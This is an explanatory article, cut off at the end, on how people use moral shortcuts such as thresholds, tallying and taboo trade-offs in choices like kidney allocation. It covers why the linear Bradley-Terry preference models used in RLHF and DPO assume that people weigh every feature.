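# Heuristics in Moral Judgment and the Learning of Human Values from Choices

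## Hard moral choices and how machines learn from them

Heuristics in moral judgment are shortcuts in which people decide what is right using only some of the facts in front of them. Research on such shortcuts goes back to the 1950s. It matters for artificial intelligence because engineers now train AI systems on people's choices, and the usual training methods treat each choice as if the person had weighed all the facts. Most of the direct evidence comes from one problem, deciding which of two patients should receive a donated kidney.

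In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants in an online survey which of the following two fictional patients should get the only available kidney.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work possible afterwards | 20 | 40 |
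| Weight | underweight | obese |

Patient A received 52.9% of the choices and patient B 47.1%. Other pairs in the same survey were easy. In one, 99.2% of the choices went to the patient who stood to gain 20 years instead of 5, had two dependents instead of none and had waited longer, even though the other patient could have worked ten more hours a week.

The pair in the table is hard to choose between because the facts favour different patients and share no common unit. Patient B would gain twice as many years of life, while patient A has someone to look after and has waited longer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lists four principles that ethicists apply to scarce medical resources: maximising benefit, treating people equally, promoting a patient's value to others, and putting the worst off first. Maximising benefit favours B, and equal treatment suggests tossing a coin. Value to others could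 favour either patient, since A has the dependent and B can work longer hours. Who counts as worst off depends on whether one looks at the years already spent waiting or at something else. Researchers who model such choices therefore have no correct answer to check against, and they generally judge a model by how well it reproduces the person's own answers.

### Heuristics

People can simplify a comparison like this by ignoring part of it. They might ask only whether each patient has any dependents, or look only at life-years. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) report several such shortcuts from interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation.

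Most of this literature uses the definition in *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011), which describes a heuristic as a strategy that "ignores part of the information" to decide more quickly, frugally or accurately than a more complex method would. People may use heuristics knowingly or unknowingly. "Shortcut" means the same thing as "heuristic" here.

The idea predates its definition and appears in Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953), which set out to describe rational choice by organisms of limited computational ability. His chooser has an aspiration level, which separates satisfactory options from unsatisfactory ones, and can accept a satisfactory option without finding the best one. According to Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint of the paper, the name for this approach, bounded rationality, first appeared in Simon's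 1957 book *Models of Man*. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described three heuristics that people use to estimate probabilities and quantities. One of them, availability, is judging how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman found these heuristics economical and usually effective, but prone to systematic and predictable errors.

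The word "accurately" sets the 2011 definition apart from the older view that a shortcut is always faster but less accurate. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier reviewed evidence that ignoring some information can produce better judgments than weighting and adding all of it, for instance when samples are small and outcomes are hard to predict. That evidence concerns judgments with a right answer, which the kidney comparison lacks. But the standard method of learning values from choices assumes that people weight and add all the information.

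### From choices to scores

A preference learner is any method that infers a person's values from their choices. In the kidney studies, it uses features, pairwise comparisons and a score.

A feature is one described fact about an option, such as a patient's number of dependents. People must choose the features before any learning starts. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked 100 people which attributes a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to take into account. Among the attributes that ought to count, age led with 80 mentions, followed by health behaviour such as drinking (53), general health (44) and dependents (18). The researchers dropped dependents and reduced each of the other three attributes to two values, which gave eight possible patients: 30 or 70 years old, having one drink a month or five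 a day, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission.

In a pairwise comparison, a person chooses between two described options. Eight patients make 28 pairs, and 289 new participants answered all of them, which produced 8,092 choices. Comparisons are popular because they are easy to answer. Most people would struggle to rate how much patient A deserves a kidney from 0 to 100, but they can choose between patients A and B.

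The learner models these choices by giving each option a score, which economists call its utility. If u(A) and u(B) are the scores of patients A and B, a person who never made a mistake would choose A whenever u(A) is greater than u(B). Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that this does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, because the score can reward or penalise anything, including a patient's past misconduct.

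The simplest common form of the score is the linear utility model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For illustration, one person's weights on three features from the opening pair might be 0.1 for each year of life gained, 1 for each dependent and 0.5 for each year of waiting. Patient A scores 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.5 and Patient B scores 20 × 0.1 + 0 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, so this person leans towards A. A second person has the same weights, except that each year of life gained counts for 0.4. A then scores 7.5 and B scores 9.5, so the second person leans towards B. The weights act as exchange rates between features, with one dependent worth ten years of life to the first person and two and a half years to the second.

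### The Bradley-Terry model

Real people are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a rule that turns scores into probabilities. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 0.5, a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. The first person above would choose patient A about 73% of the time, and the second would choose patient B about 88% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every patient's score would not change any prediction. The scores show only how the patients rank and how far apart they are.

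Freedman and colleagues write the model in an equivalent form, in which each patient i has a positive strength pᵢ and the probability of choosing i over j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Setting pᵢ = exp(u(i)) turns one form into the other. Their example has three patients and 100 imagined choices per pair. Patient a beats b 63 times, a beats c 72 times and b beats c 58 times. The best-fitting strengths are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c, and these predict 64, 71 and 59 wins.

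The fit is close but not exact. On the score scale, 63 wins in 100 correspond to a gap of 0.53, and 58 wins to a gap of 0.32. If each patient has a single score, the gap between a and c must be the sum of these, 0.85, which corresponds to 70 wins. The imagined people chose a over c 72 times, and the fitting procedure spreads this small discrepancy over all three pairs.

When patients are described by their features, the learner estimates a weight for each feature instead of a separate strength for each patient. Suppose someone faces the opening pair and picks A. That answer had a probability of 0.73 under the first set of weights above and 0.12 under the second, so it counts in favour of the first set. For any set of weights, the learner multiplies together the probabilities of all the recorded choices, and it looks for the weights that make this product as large as possible. This is logistic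 regression on the differences between the two options' features. Boerstler and colleagues ran it separately for each participant, using up to 600 answers to estimate the weights of five features.

The learner can only choose among the decision rules it can represent. This set of rules is its model class, which many papers call a "hypothesis class". The linear utility model is one class, and its members differ only in their weights. Decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, are another, and neural networks are a much larger one. Keswani and colleagues (2024) describe learning as a loop: show the person a comparison, record the answer, find the member of the class that best fits all the answers so far, and repeat. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers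 studying moral decisions have mostly chosen either simple classes, such as linear models and decision trees, or classes whose workings people cannot readily inspect, such as neural networks.

### From kidneys to language models

The Bradley-Terry formula covers two options. Its generalisation to any number of options, including actions such as a robot's next movement, is Boltzmann rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify it as the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning. The probability of a choice c is proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

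P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The probability of choosing an option is the exponential of β times its utility, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all available options. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. With three options of utility 2, 1 and 0, a β of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a β of 3 gives the best option about 0.95. With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Choices alone cannot separate β from the size of the utilities, because only their product enters the formula, so someone with strong preferences who chooses unreliably can look the same as someone with mild preferences who chooses reliably.

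In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what a person does and looks for a reward function that the behaviour approximately maximises, often using this rule. Chatbot training relies on the comparison version. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see a prompt and two responses and mark the better one. Engineers then train a reward model, a network that assigns each response a single number, and adjust the language model to produce responses with high numbers. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common training objective for reward models is based on Bradley-Terry, and pairwise comparisons persist because they are simple and fit naturally into probabilistic models of choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences, which is the same calculation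 as in the kidney example, with responses in place of patients.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It keeps the same formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes DPO as replacing the explicit reward model with an implicit reward difference.

The linear part of the kidney model carries over less completely to reward models. Some theoretical work keeps it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for example, defines the reward as a weighted sum of known features, with different weights for different types of people. In most practical reward models, however, a large neural network computes the score from the text, and one quality of a response need not offset another at a fixed rate.

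### What the method assumes about the chooser

Researchers can use the formula without believing that values are literally numbers. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends reading Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complex process. Still, with a linear utility model, the calculation relies on four assumptions about the person who chose, and how much the learned weights reveal about that person's values depends on how well those assumptions hold.

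- The person has one score for each option, and it stays the same from one question to the next and from one day to the next. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the core of this formally for language models: a single reward function exists whose differences yield the choice probabilities for every prompt and every pair of responses. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a strong assumption. It implies that someone who usually prefers A to B and B to C will also usually prefer A to C.

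- The person uses all the features. Any feature with a weight other than zero moves the score whenever the two patients differ on it, however slightly. If a year of waiting counts for 0.5, then a month counts for about 0.04, and the person takes that into account too.

- The person trades features off at constant rates. A first dependent adds as much to the score as a third, and ten extra years of life are worth the same to a patient who would otherwise gain five as to one who would gain twenty.

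- The person's errors are random, and they become rarer as the gap between the scores grows. Someone may choose the lower-scoring patient by a slip or a passing mood, often when the scores are close and hardly ever when they are far apart.

There is some direct evidence for the last of these. Boerstler and colleagues repeated six of their comparisons in every session over two weeks. On the three controversial pairs, participants answered more consistently the further apart their estimated scores for the two patients were, with a rank correlation of 0.54. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers estimated each person's scores from all of that person's answers, and about a fifth of those were answers to the repeated pairs. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the switching alone will bring their estimated scores for those patients close together.

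## How people simplify a comparison between two options

Keswani and colleagues asked 20 members of the US public to talk through their kidney decisions, and many described a process other than a weighted sum of all the facts. The researchers recruited the participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and interviewed them between January and July 2024.

Each interviewee imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. They said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained their reasons aloud. The patients differed in life-years to gain, dependents, obesity, weekly work hours, years of waiting and past serious crimes. A script built the first comparison from two features the interviewee had just called relevant, so that each feature favored a different patient. For example, one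 patient might have three dependents and one year of waiting, and the other no dependents and seven years of waiting.

The other two comparisons were the same for everyone and came from the survey by Boerstler and colleagues, where people had often changed their answers to them. In the five-year pair, patient A had five more years of life to gain, one more dependent and a normal weight, while patient B could work longer hours and had waited two years longer. Fourteen of the 20 people chose A. In the ten-year pair, patient A had one dependent and ten years to gain, while patient B had no dependents and twenty years to gain. Twelve chose A.

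### Cutting the comparison down

Interviewees used some rules to simplify a comparison before deciding. The simplest was to drop any feature they thought should not count. Most interviewees dropped work hours, either because they considered them medically irrelevant or because they thought it unfair to allocate kidneys by productivity. Some dropped dependents as unfair to people without children. Dropping a feature is a mistake when it carries information about something the person does care about. One interviewee had said that work hours should not matter, but then hesitated over the five-year pair because the hours seemed to indicate a patient's quality of life.

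A person who uses a threshold rule considers only whether a quantity reaches a cutoff. Three interviewees asked only whether a patient had any dependents. One of them did not want to weigh one child losing a parent against two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Four counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years. That cutoff probably came from the interview itself, since the researchers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Altogether, 10 of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way.

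Thresholds exaggerate small differences across the cutoff and ignore large ones above it. If the cutoff is five years, a patient who has waited four years and eleven months gets no credit, while one who has waited two months longer gets full credit. A patient who has waited five years and one who has waited nine get the same credit.

A person using a difference cutoff treats two patients as tied on a feature if the gap between their values is below some minimum. Seven interviewees simplified comparisons this way. In the five-year pair, one of them dismissed the two-year gap in waiting time as small and decided based on life-years.

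The weakness of a difference cutoff is that small gaps add up. Suppose someone ignores gaps of less than three life-years and then goes by dependents, and three patients need a kidney:

| | Life-years to gain | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 14 | 0 |
| David | 12 | 1 |
| Elena | 10 | 2 |

This person prefers David to Carla, because a difference of two life-years is too small to matter and David has a dependent. They prefer Elena to David for the same reason. But they prefer Carla to Elena, because Carla would gain four more years, which is enough to matter. These preferences are circular, so giving each patient a single score cannot reproduce them. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) lists circular preferences, which Tversky had reported in 1969, among the findings that led psychologists to look for alternatives to weighted adding.

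### Reaching a choice

After shortening the comparison, a person can choose between the patients with the prominent-feature rule. The person ranks the features by importance and picks the patient who does better on the most important one. If the patients are equal on that feature, the person moves to the next. Eight interviewees settled a difficult comparison by a single feature, usually after pruning the others. One called life-years the top priority and said that dependents mattered only if the life-years were close, which combines the prominent-feature rule with a difference cutoff.

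Two people can use this rule and still disagree. For the ten-year pair, one interviewee said they were "in a spot of indecisiveness" and decided by life-years, which favoured B. Another thought that the good and bad points cancelled out and decided by time on the waiting list.

The plain version of the rule, which chooses the patient who does better on the most important feature, fails when the patients differ only slightly on that feature. One extra month of life then outweighs any number of dependents. Ignoring differences below a cutoff prevents this, but it can make preferences circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

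Take-the-best is one of two close relatives of the rule that psychologists have studied. A person checks features in order of validity, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and guesses if they differ on none (*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, 2026). *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) explains validity with pairs of films in which you know the director of only one. If you enjoy that film in 80% of such pairs, knowing the director has a validity of 0.8. The kidney comparison has no correct answer from which to calculate validity, so the person has to rank the features by how important they think each one is.

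The other related heuristic is elimination by aspects, which Tversky proposed in 1972. In the version that Payne and colleagues programmed, the person starts with the most important feature, removes every option that falls below a cutoff on it, and moves to the next feature until one option remains. If the first feature is life-years gained and the cutoff is 12, a patient who would gain 10 is removed at the first step. If the two patients would gain 14 and 20 years, both remain, and the six-year difference does not affect the choice.

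Someone who tallies gives a point for each feature to the patient who does better on it, and the patient with more points gets the kidney. This requires knowing which direction is better for each feature, but not how the features rank in importance. Four interviewees assigned points or scores. In the five-year pair, one of them gave A three points, for dependents, life-years and normal weight, and gave B two, for work hours and waiting time. This interviewee added that dependents and life-years weighed more, so the method was partly a weighted sum. When the points were tied in the ten-year pair, the same interviewee used the most important feature to decide. Another interviewee tried to count points, found the patients equal and struggled to decide.

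Tallying fails when one difference is much larger than the rest. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) points out that tallying counts only the direction of each difference, so a single large one cannot sway the result. The count also depends on how someone divides up the facts. A person who gives one point for youth and another for life-years may be counting much the same advantage twice.

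Some interviewees let the importance of one feature depend on another, and settled how much it should count before comparing the patients. Two interviewees said that child dependents mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young, which they took as a sign that the children were too. Using the patient's age as a proxy fails for a fifty-five-year-old with a small child. Another interviewee respected time on the waiting list but would let a new arrival with one year to live go ahead of someone who had waited ten years and had less need.

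These rules can lead to different choices only when some features favor one patient and some favor the other. One interviewee dismissed work hours and waiting time in the five-year pair, found A ahead on every remaining feature and decided quickly. Keswani and colleagues found that other interviewees also decided quickly whenever all the features they cared about favored one patient. It is hard to tell from such easy choices how a person decides, because the prominent-feature rule, tallying and weighted adding all lead to the same patient.

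People could also use any of these procedures for non-moral choices, such as choosing a flat. Omission bias (judging harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful failures to act) and the refusal of taboo trade-offs, such as money for lives, are more specific to moral judgment.

### One pair, three rules

To see how much the choice of rule matters, take a new pair of patients.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
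|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 2 | 0 |
| Life-years to gain | 10 | 18 |
| Years on the waiting list | 7 | 4 |

Someone who puts life-years first chooses B, because 18 is more than 10, and never looks at the rest.

Someone else combines tallying with two threshold rules, giving one point for more life-years, one for having any dependents and one for having waited more than six years. B gets the first point and A gets the other two, so A wins 2 to 1.

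A third person weighs all three features, giving 1 point per life-year, 3 per dependent and 0.5 per year of waiting. A scores 10 + 6 + 3.5 = 19.5 and B scores 18 + 0 + 2 = 20. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this person would choose B about 62% of the time.

Two of the three people choose B, for quite different reasons. Small changes to the patients separate them:

| Change to the original pair | Life-years first | One point each | Weighted sum |
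|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | A, 2 to 1 | B, 20 to 19.5 |
| A has a third dependent | B | A, 2 to 1 | A, 22.5 to 20 |
| A has waited 6 years, not 7 | B | tie, 1 to 1 | B, 20 to 19 |
| B would gain 17 years, not 18 | B | A, 2 to 1 | A, 19.5 to 19 |

Giving A a third dependent affects only the person who uses a weighted sum, who now chooses A about 92% of the time. The person who puts life-years first does not look at dependents, and the person who counts points has already given A the point for having any. Taking a year off A's wait matters most to the person who counts points, because the wait then falls below the cutoff.

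The person who puts life-years first gives the same answer in every row. They would switch to A if their difference cutoff were too large for a gap of eight life-years to count and dependents came next.

Tallying also differs from adding up the raw numbers with equal weights, although psychologists sometimes treat the two together. A's numbers add up to 2 + 10 + 7 = 19 and B's to 0 + 18 + 4 = 22, so B wins. If the table listed waiting time in months instead of years, A would win by 96 to 66. A tally counts who does better on each feature, so A wins 2 to 1 in either unit.

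### What people can say about their own method

After the comparisons, Keswani and colleagues showed the interviewees five descriptions of how someone might decide: going with one's gut, choosing the option one would regret least, choosing the most satisfying option, using a series of if-then statements with cutoffs, and giving each feature a priority weight. Most interviewees said weights matched their own method best, with if-then statements next.

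This is only weak support for the linear utility model. When the interviewers asked for the weights, people could say that one feature mattered more than another but could not give precise numbers. The description was also broad. It included trying to "add and/or compare the weights", and someone who goes only by the most important feature could reasonably agree that they compare weights.

Some interviewees had not settled on a method or an opinion. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. Two of these four changed their minds about dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their choice. A person who fills in the missing details differently on different days could give different answers even if their values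 stayed the same.

The interviews have several limitations. They covered only twenty people from one country, so they cannot show how common each rule is. The researchers chose comparisons they expected to be difficult, which may have encouraged simplification. The choices were hypothetical, and each person made only three, too few to check whether they followed the rule they described. Many interviewees also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. The task encouraged this confusion because they had to choose a patient and propose a system at the same time.

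People may also misreport their reasons. One interviewee said that waiting time counted for more in the ten-year pair than in the five-year pair because the patients in the ten-year pair were closer in dependents and life-years. But according to the figures other interviewees read out, the gap in life-years was twice as large in the ten-year pair, and the gap in dependents was one in both. This person may well have given waiting time more weight, but not for the stated reason. Keswani and colleagues think that what people said while choosing was more informative than how they later described their method. I agree, but even the reasons given at the time need testing against many more choices, which is what models that include these rules are for.

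### When one reason is enough

The interviews show that the same person may weigh several facts in one comparison and use a single fact in another. Payne and colleagues explained such switching as a trade-off between effort and accuracy. Others had already suggested that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of a decision method. Payne and colleagues worked out how much effort each method takes and how accurate it is under different conditions, then checked whether people switched accordingly.

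They measured effort by breaking each rule into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counting the steps. They measured accuracy against the weighted sum:

accuracy = (score of the rule's choice − score of a random choice) / (best available score − score of a random choice)

A rule that always finds the option with the highest weighted score gets 1, and choosing at random gets 0.

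They then ran ten rules on randomly generated problems with two, five or eight options and equally varied numbers of features. When the features had similar weights, adding up the values without weights reached an accuracy of 0.89 with about half the steps of weighted adding. When the weights were very unequal, the prominent-feature rule reached 0.90 with about 40% of the steps. (The first figure is for problems that could include an option worse than another on every feature.)

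An example explains the second result. Suppose three yes-or-no features have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The first feature outweighs the other two combined, and the second outweighs the third, so weighted adding and the prominent-feature rule always lead to the same choice. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, the second and third features together outweigh the first, so ignoring them is sometimes a mistake.

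Tallying did reasonably well when the problems included options that were worse than another on every feature, but very badly once the researchers removed those options. This matters for the kidney case because in a hard comparison between two patients, neither is worse on every feature.

Time pressure changed how the rules ranked by accuracy. With a limit of 50 steps, the accuracy of weighted adding fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one type of problem, while the average accuracy of elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Someone who starts by comparing all the options on the most important feature has at least a rough comparison when time runs out, while someone who scores each option completely before turning to the next may not reach the last one.

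To see whether people adapt this way, Payne and colleagues gave 16 Duke University students 40 choices each. Every choice was among four gambles with payoffs of up to $9.99. Boxes on a computer screen hid the payoffs and probabilities, and a box opened only while the student held the mouse pointer over it, so the researchers could record what each student looked at and in what order.

With a 15-second limit, the students opened about 17 boxes per choice instead of 35, and looked at each for less time. They also spent slightly more of their time on the most likely outcome, 40% instead of 37%. The gambles' probabilities had a larger effect on this share, which was 44% when the probabilities were very unequal and 34% when they were similar. Students also compared the gambles one outcome at a time more often when the probabilities were very unequal. Unequal probabilities change which rule is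 accurate without making any rule easier to carry out, so the students seem to have been responding to accuracy as well as saving effort.

In *The Adaptive Decision Maker*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1993) developed this into a general account of how people choose a strategy. But people do not always adapt well. *When time is money* reports experiments in which delay cost money. Participants generally adjusted, but those whose goal was accuracy earned less than those whose goal was to save effort.

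In more recent work, Binz and colleagues predict that how people choose depends on what they already know about the features. If you know which features matter most, but not by how much, you can often decide using just the most important one. If you know only that more of each feature is better, it makes sense to weight them equally. If you know neither, you have to learn a separate weight for each feature from experience. They derived these predictions from a model that learns decision strategies with limited computing resources, and report that most participants in three experiments followed them.

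Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, asked whether the structure of everyday problems could produce the same strategies. They had the language model Claude 2 generate about 7,000 realistic prediction problems for each of the three situations, and trained a neural network on each set. This training gave the networks "ecological priors", or expectations about what such problems are usually like. The researchers then tested the networks on the tasks from Binz and colleagues. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the weights are equal, to measure how unevenly the networks weighted four features.

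| What the training problems provided | Strategy in people, according to Binz and colleagues | Gini coefficient of the network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| The order of importance | One reason | 0.34 |
| The direction of each feature | Equal weights | 0.07 |
| Neither | Weighted combination | 0.18 |

The order matches, but "one reason" overstates the result in the top row. A network that used only one of four features would have a coefficient of 0.75. Weights of 0.48, 0.29, 0.16 and 0.07 give a coefficient of 0.34, and anyone with those weights still uses several features.

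Jagadish and colleagues also reanalysed human data from Binz and colleagues, in which 27 participants predicted the winners of an alien sports competition and learned the right answer after every trial. Their model fit an estimated 73% of participants best with two features and 63% with four, ahead of single-feature and equal-weight models. These participants did not know the order or direction of the features, so the comparison supports only the bottom row of the table. The human evidence for the other two rows comes from the experiments by Binz and colleagues.

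Nobody has run the same test on moral choices. People in the kidney interviews could usually say which features mattered more but not by how much, and Binz and colleagues predict one-reason decisions in roughly that situation. Eight of them settled a hard comparison by one feature, while four assigned points. But participants in the alien competition could find out that they were wrong, whereas people in the kidney interviews had no way to learn from them that they had ranked life-years and dependents in the wrong order.

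## Shortcuts particular to morality, and whether they are mistakes

Shortcuts particular to moral judgment raise a harder problem than thresholds or tallying. Someone who ignores a two-year gap in waiting time will usually admit that two years count for something, but someone who refuses to put a price on a life, or who thinks killing is worse than letting die, will often say that morality requires this. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether such judgments are errors, and the answer affects what a preference learner should learn from them.

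### Answering an easier question

In 2002, Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that many heuristics work by attribute substitution. When a person finds one thing, the target attribute, hard to judge, they judge something easier instead, usually without noticing. In the availability heuristic, for example, people who don't know whether suicide or homicide causes more deaths may go by which kind of death comes to mind more easily.

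Substitution differs from dropping a feature in that someone who substitutes believes they have answered the original question, whereas the interviewees who ignored work hours knew they were ignoring them.

Kahneman and Sunstein (2005), in *Cognitive Psychology of Moral Intuitions*, argue that moral intuitions work much like other intuitions, and that indignation makes them distinctive. In a 1993 study of punishment, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had caused harm. In one version, a higher penalty would push the company to make a safer product. In the other, it would push the company to stop making the product, which would leave less safe ones on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both. In experiments from 2000, the chance of catching the wrongdoer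 made no difference to the damages people awarded, although a wrong that usually goes undetected needs a higher penalty to deter it. Perhaps people based the amount a company should pay on how outraged they felt, and their outrage was the same in every version.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues instead that people ignored the consequences because they understood the role they had been given. In her view, people know that a court's job is to decide what this defendant deserves, and that legislatures and agencies deal with the wider effects. They also lack the facts they would need to use the extra information, such as how much wrongdoing a higher penalty would prevent. The experiments as described do not rule out this explanation.

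In 2010, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman extended attribute substitution to moral judgment in general. On most moral theories, wrongness is hard to observe directly. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of an act, or check whether everyone affected could agree to it, so people need something easier to go by. This account is plausible but difficult to confirm. A researcher can show that people misjudged the number of suicides by looking it up, but to show that a moral judgment is mistaken, the researcher has to say what the target attribute was, and moral theories disagree about that.

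### Harm by action and harm by omission

Omission bias affects choices as well as judgments. People may choose not to act even when acting would do less harm. The best-known demonstration is a 1990 study of vaccination by Ritov and Baron. Participants imagined a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some of the children who received it. The participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child.

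If a disease kills 10 in 10,000 children, a parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept a vaccine that kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many people set a much lower limit, and the average limit among those who were reluctant was about 5 in 10,000. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that kills 7 in 10,000, leaving the child with the disease's risk of 10 in 10,000.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 21 samples in a meta-analysis of omission bias in 2022 and found a moderate average effect of 0.45 standard deviations. The interval around it was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs of publication bias. The effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. (Language models show the bias too.)

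It is less clear what people are responding to. The psychologist Christopher Anderson points out that acting usually also means changing the status quo, interfering with nature and causing harm directly, and that people sometimes favour action instead. He speculates that people notice the results of what they do more often than the results of what they fail to do. They would then remember more losses from acting and come to see it as riskier.

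An experiment on car safety suggests another possible cause. In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the first car, which was almost twice as dangerous. People took the lower risk when they chose between 2% and 1.01% without a potentially deadly airbag, so they understood the numbers. Buying either car is an action, so omission bias cannot explain the result. People seem especially averse to harm from something meant to protect them. A vaccine is also meant to protect, so some of the reluctance in the vaccination study may have the same cause.

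### Lives against money

In 1997, Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock described a further kind of resistance. On their account, people treat some values, such as human life and friendship, as sacred, and others, such as money and convenience, as secular. Giving up something sacred for something secular is a taboo trade-off. An example would be selling a kidney to the richer of two patients who need it. A choice between two sacred values, such as deciding which of the two patients gets the kidney, is tragic but not taboo.

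*Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence. Tetlock and colleagues found in 2000 that people who had merely read about taboo trades, such as the sale of US citizenship, expressed outrage and said they were more inclined to volunteer for a good cause. A later survey asked people about a government's plan to spend less on cleaning up a hazardous waste site. The clean-up would save 200 lives instead of 400, and the $100 million left over would go towards the deficit and tax cuts. Between 35% and 72% of people agreed with the plan, depending on how it was described. Agreement was much higher when the description added that the government had concluded that this was morally the right thing to do.

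A linear utility model cannot represent this resistance, because it allows people to trade any feature for any other at a constant rate. Chorus and colleagues therefore added a penalty. They considered a choice between the current situation and a proposed policy j:

V(j) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ + τ·I(j)

Each x is the change the policy makes to one feature, and each β is the weight of that feature. I(j) is 1 if the policy makes a sacred feature worse and a secular feature better, and 0 otherwise. The researchers expected τ, the penalty, to be negative. The penalty applies to a policy that accepts more deaths to save money, but not to one that spends money to prevent deaths.

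In the version of the model that could be estimated, the penalty applies to a policy once, however many lives are lost and however much money is saved. The exchange rate between lives and money is therefore no longer constant, but a large enough saving can still outweigh the penalty because it is finite. The model thus describes people who are reluctant to trade lives for money, but not those who would refuse however large the saving.

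To test the model, Chorus and colleagues asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 road investment schemes. Each scheme raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, travel time by 20 minutes a day, serious injuries by 100 a year and road deaths by 5 a year.

For the scheme that cuts tax and travel time but increases injuries and deaths, the estimated weights add 1.05 for the tax cut and 0.57 for the shorter journey, and subtract 1.01 for the injuries and 0.69 for the deaths. The total is −0.08, which the penalty of 0.44 lowers to −0.52. The current situation scores 0.63, which is 1.15 higher, so the model predicts that 24% of the commuters would support the scheme. Without the penalty, the same weights would predict 33%. Actual support was 29%. An ordinary linear model, fitted to the same data without a penalty, predicts 21%.

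Across the nine schemes that involved a taboo trade, the penalty reduced the average prediction error from 3.65 to 2.68 percentage points. But the evidence for the penalty is weak. The estimate was significant at the 5% level only on a one-tailed test, and after adjusting for the extra parameter, the models with and without the penalty fit the data equally well. In another version, the penalty varied from person to person, with a mean of −0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.53. Under the model's assumption that these penalties were normally distributed, about a third of people would favour a scheme *because* it traded safety for money. It seems more likely that this assumption is wrong, but people clearly differed a lot.

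*Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger tests on Dutch health policy. In the first, 708 people chose between pairs of health insurance policies that differed in patient deaths and monthly premiums. The researchers estimated one penalty for policies that combined more deaths with a premium below the current one, and another for policies that raised both deaths and premiums but raised premiums less than the alternative did.

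| What people would pay per month | Model without penalties | Model with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| To save 1,000 lives | €1.98 | €0.57 |
| To avoid a taboo trade that cuts the premium | not estimated | €20.26 |
| To avoid a taboo trade in which the premium still rises | not estimated | €9.23 |

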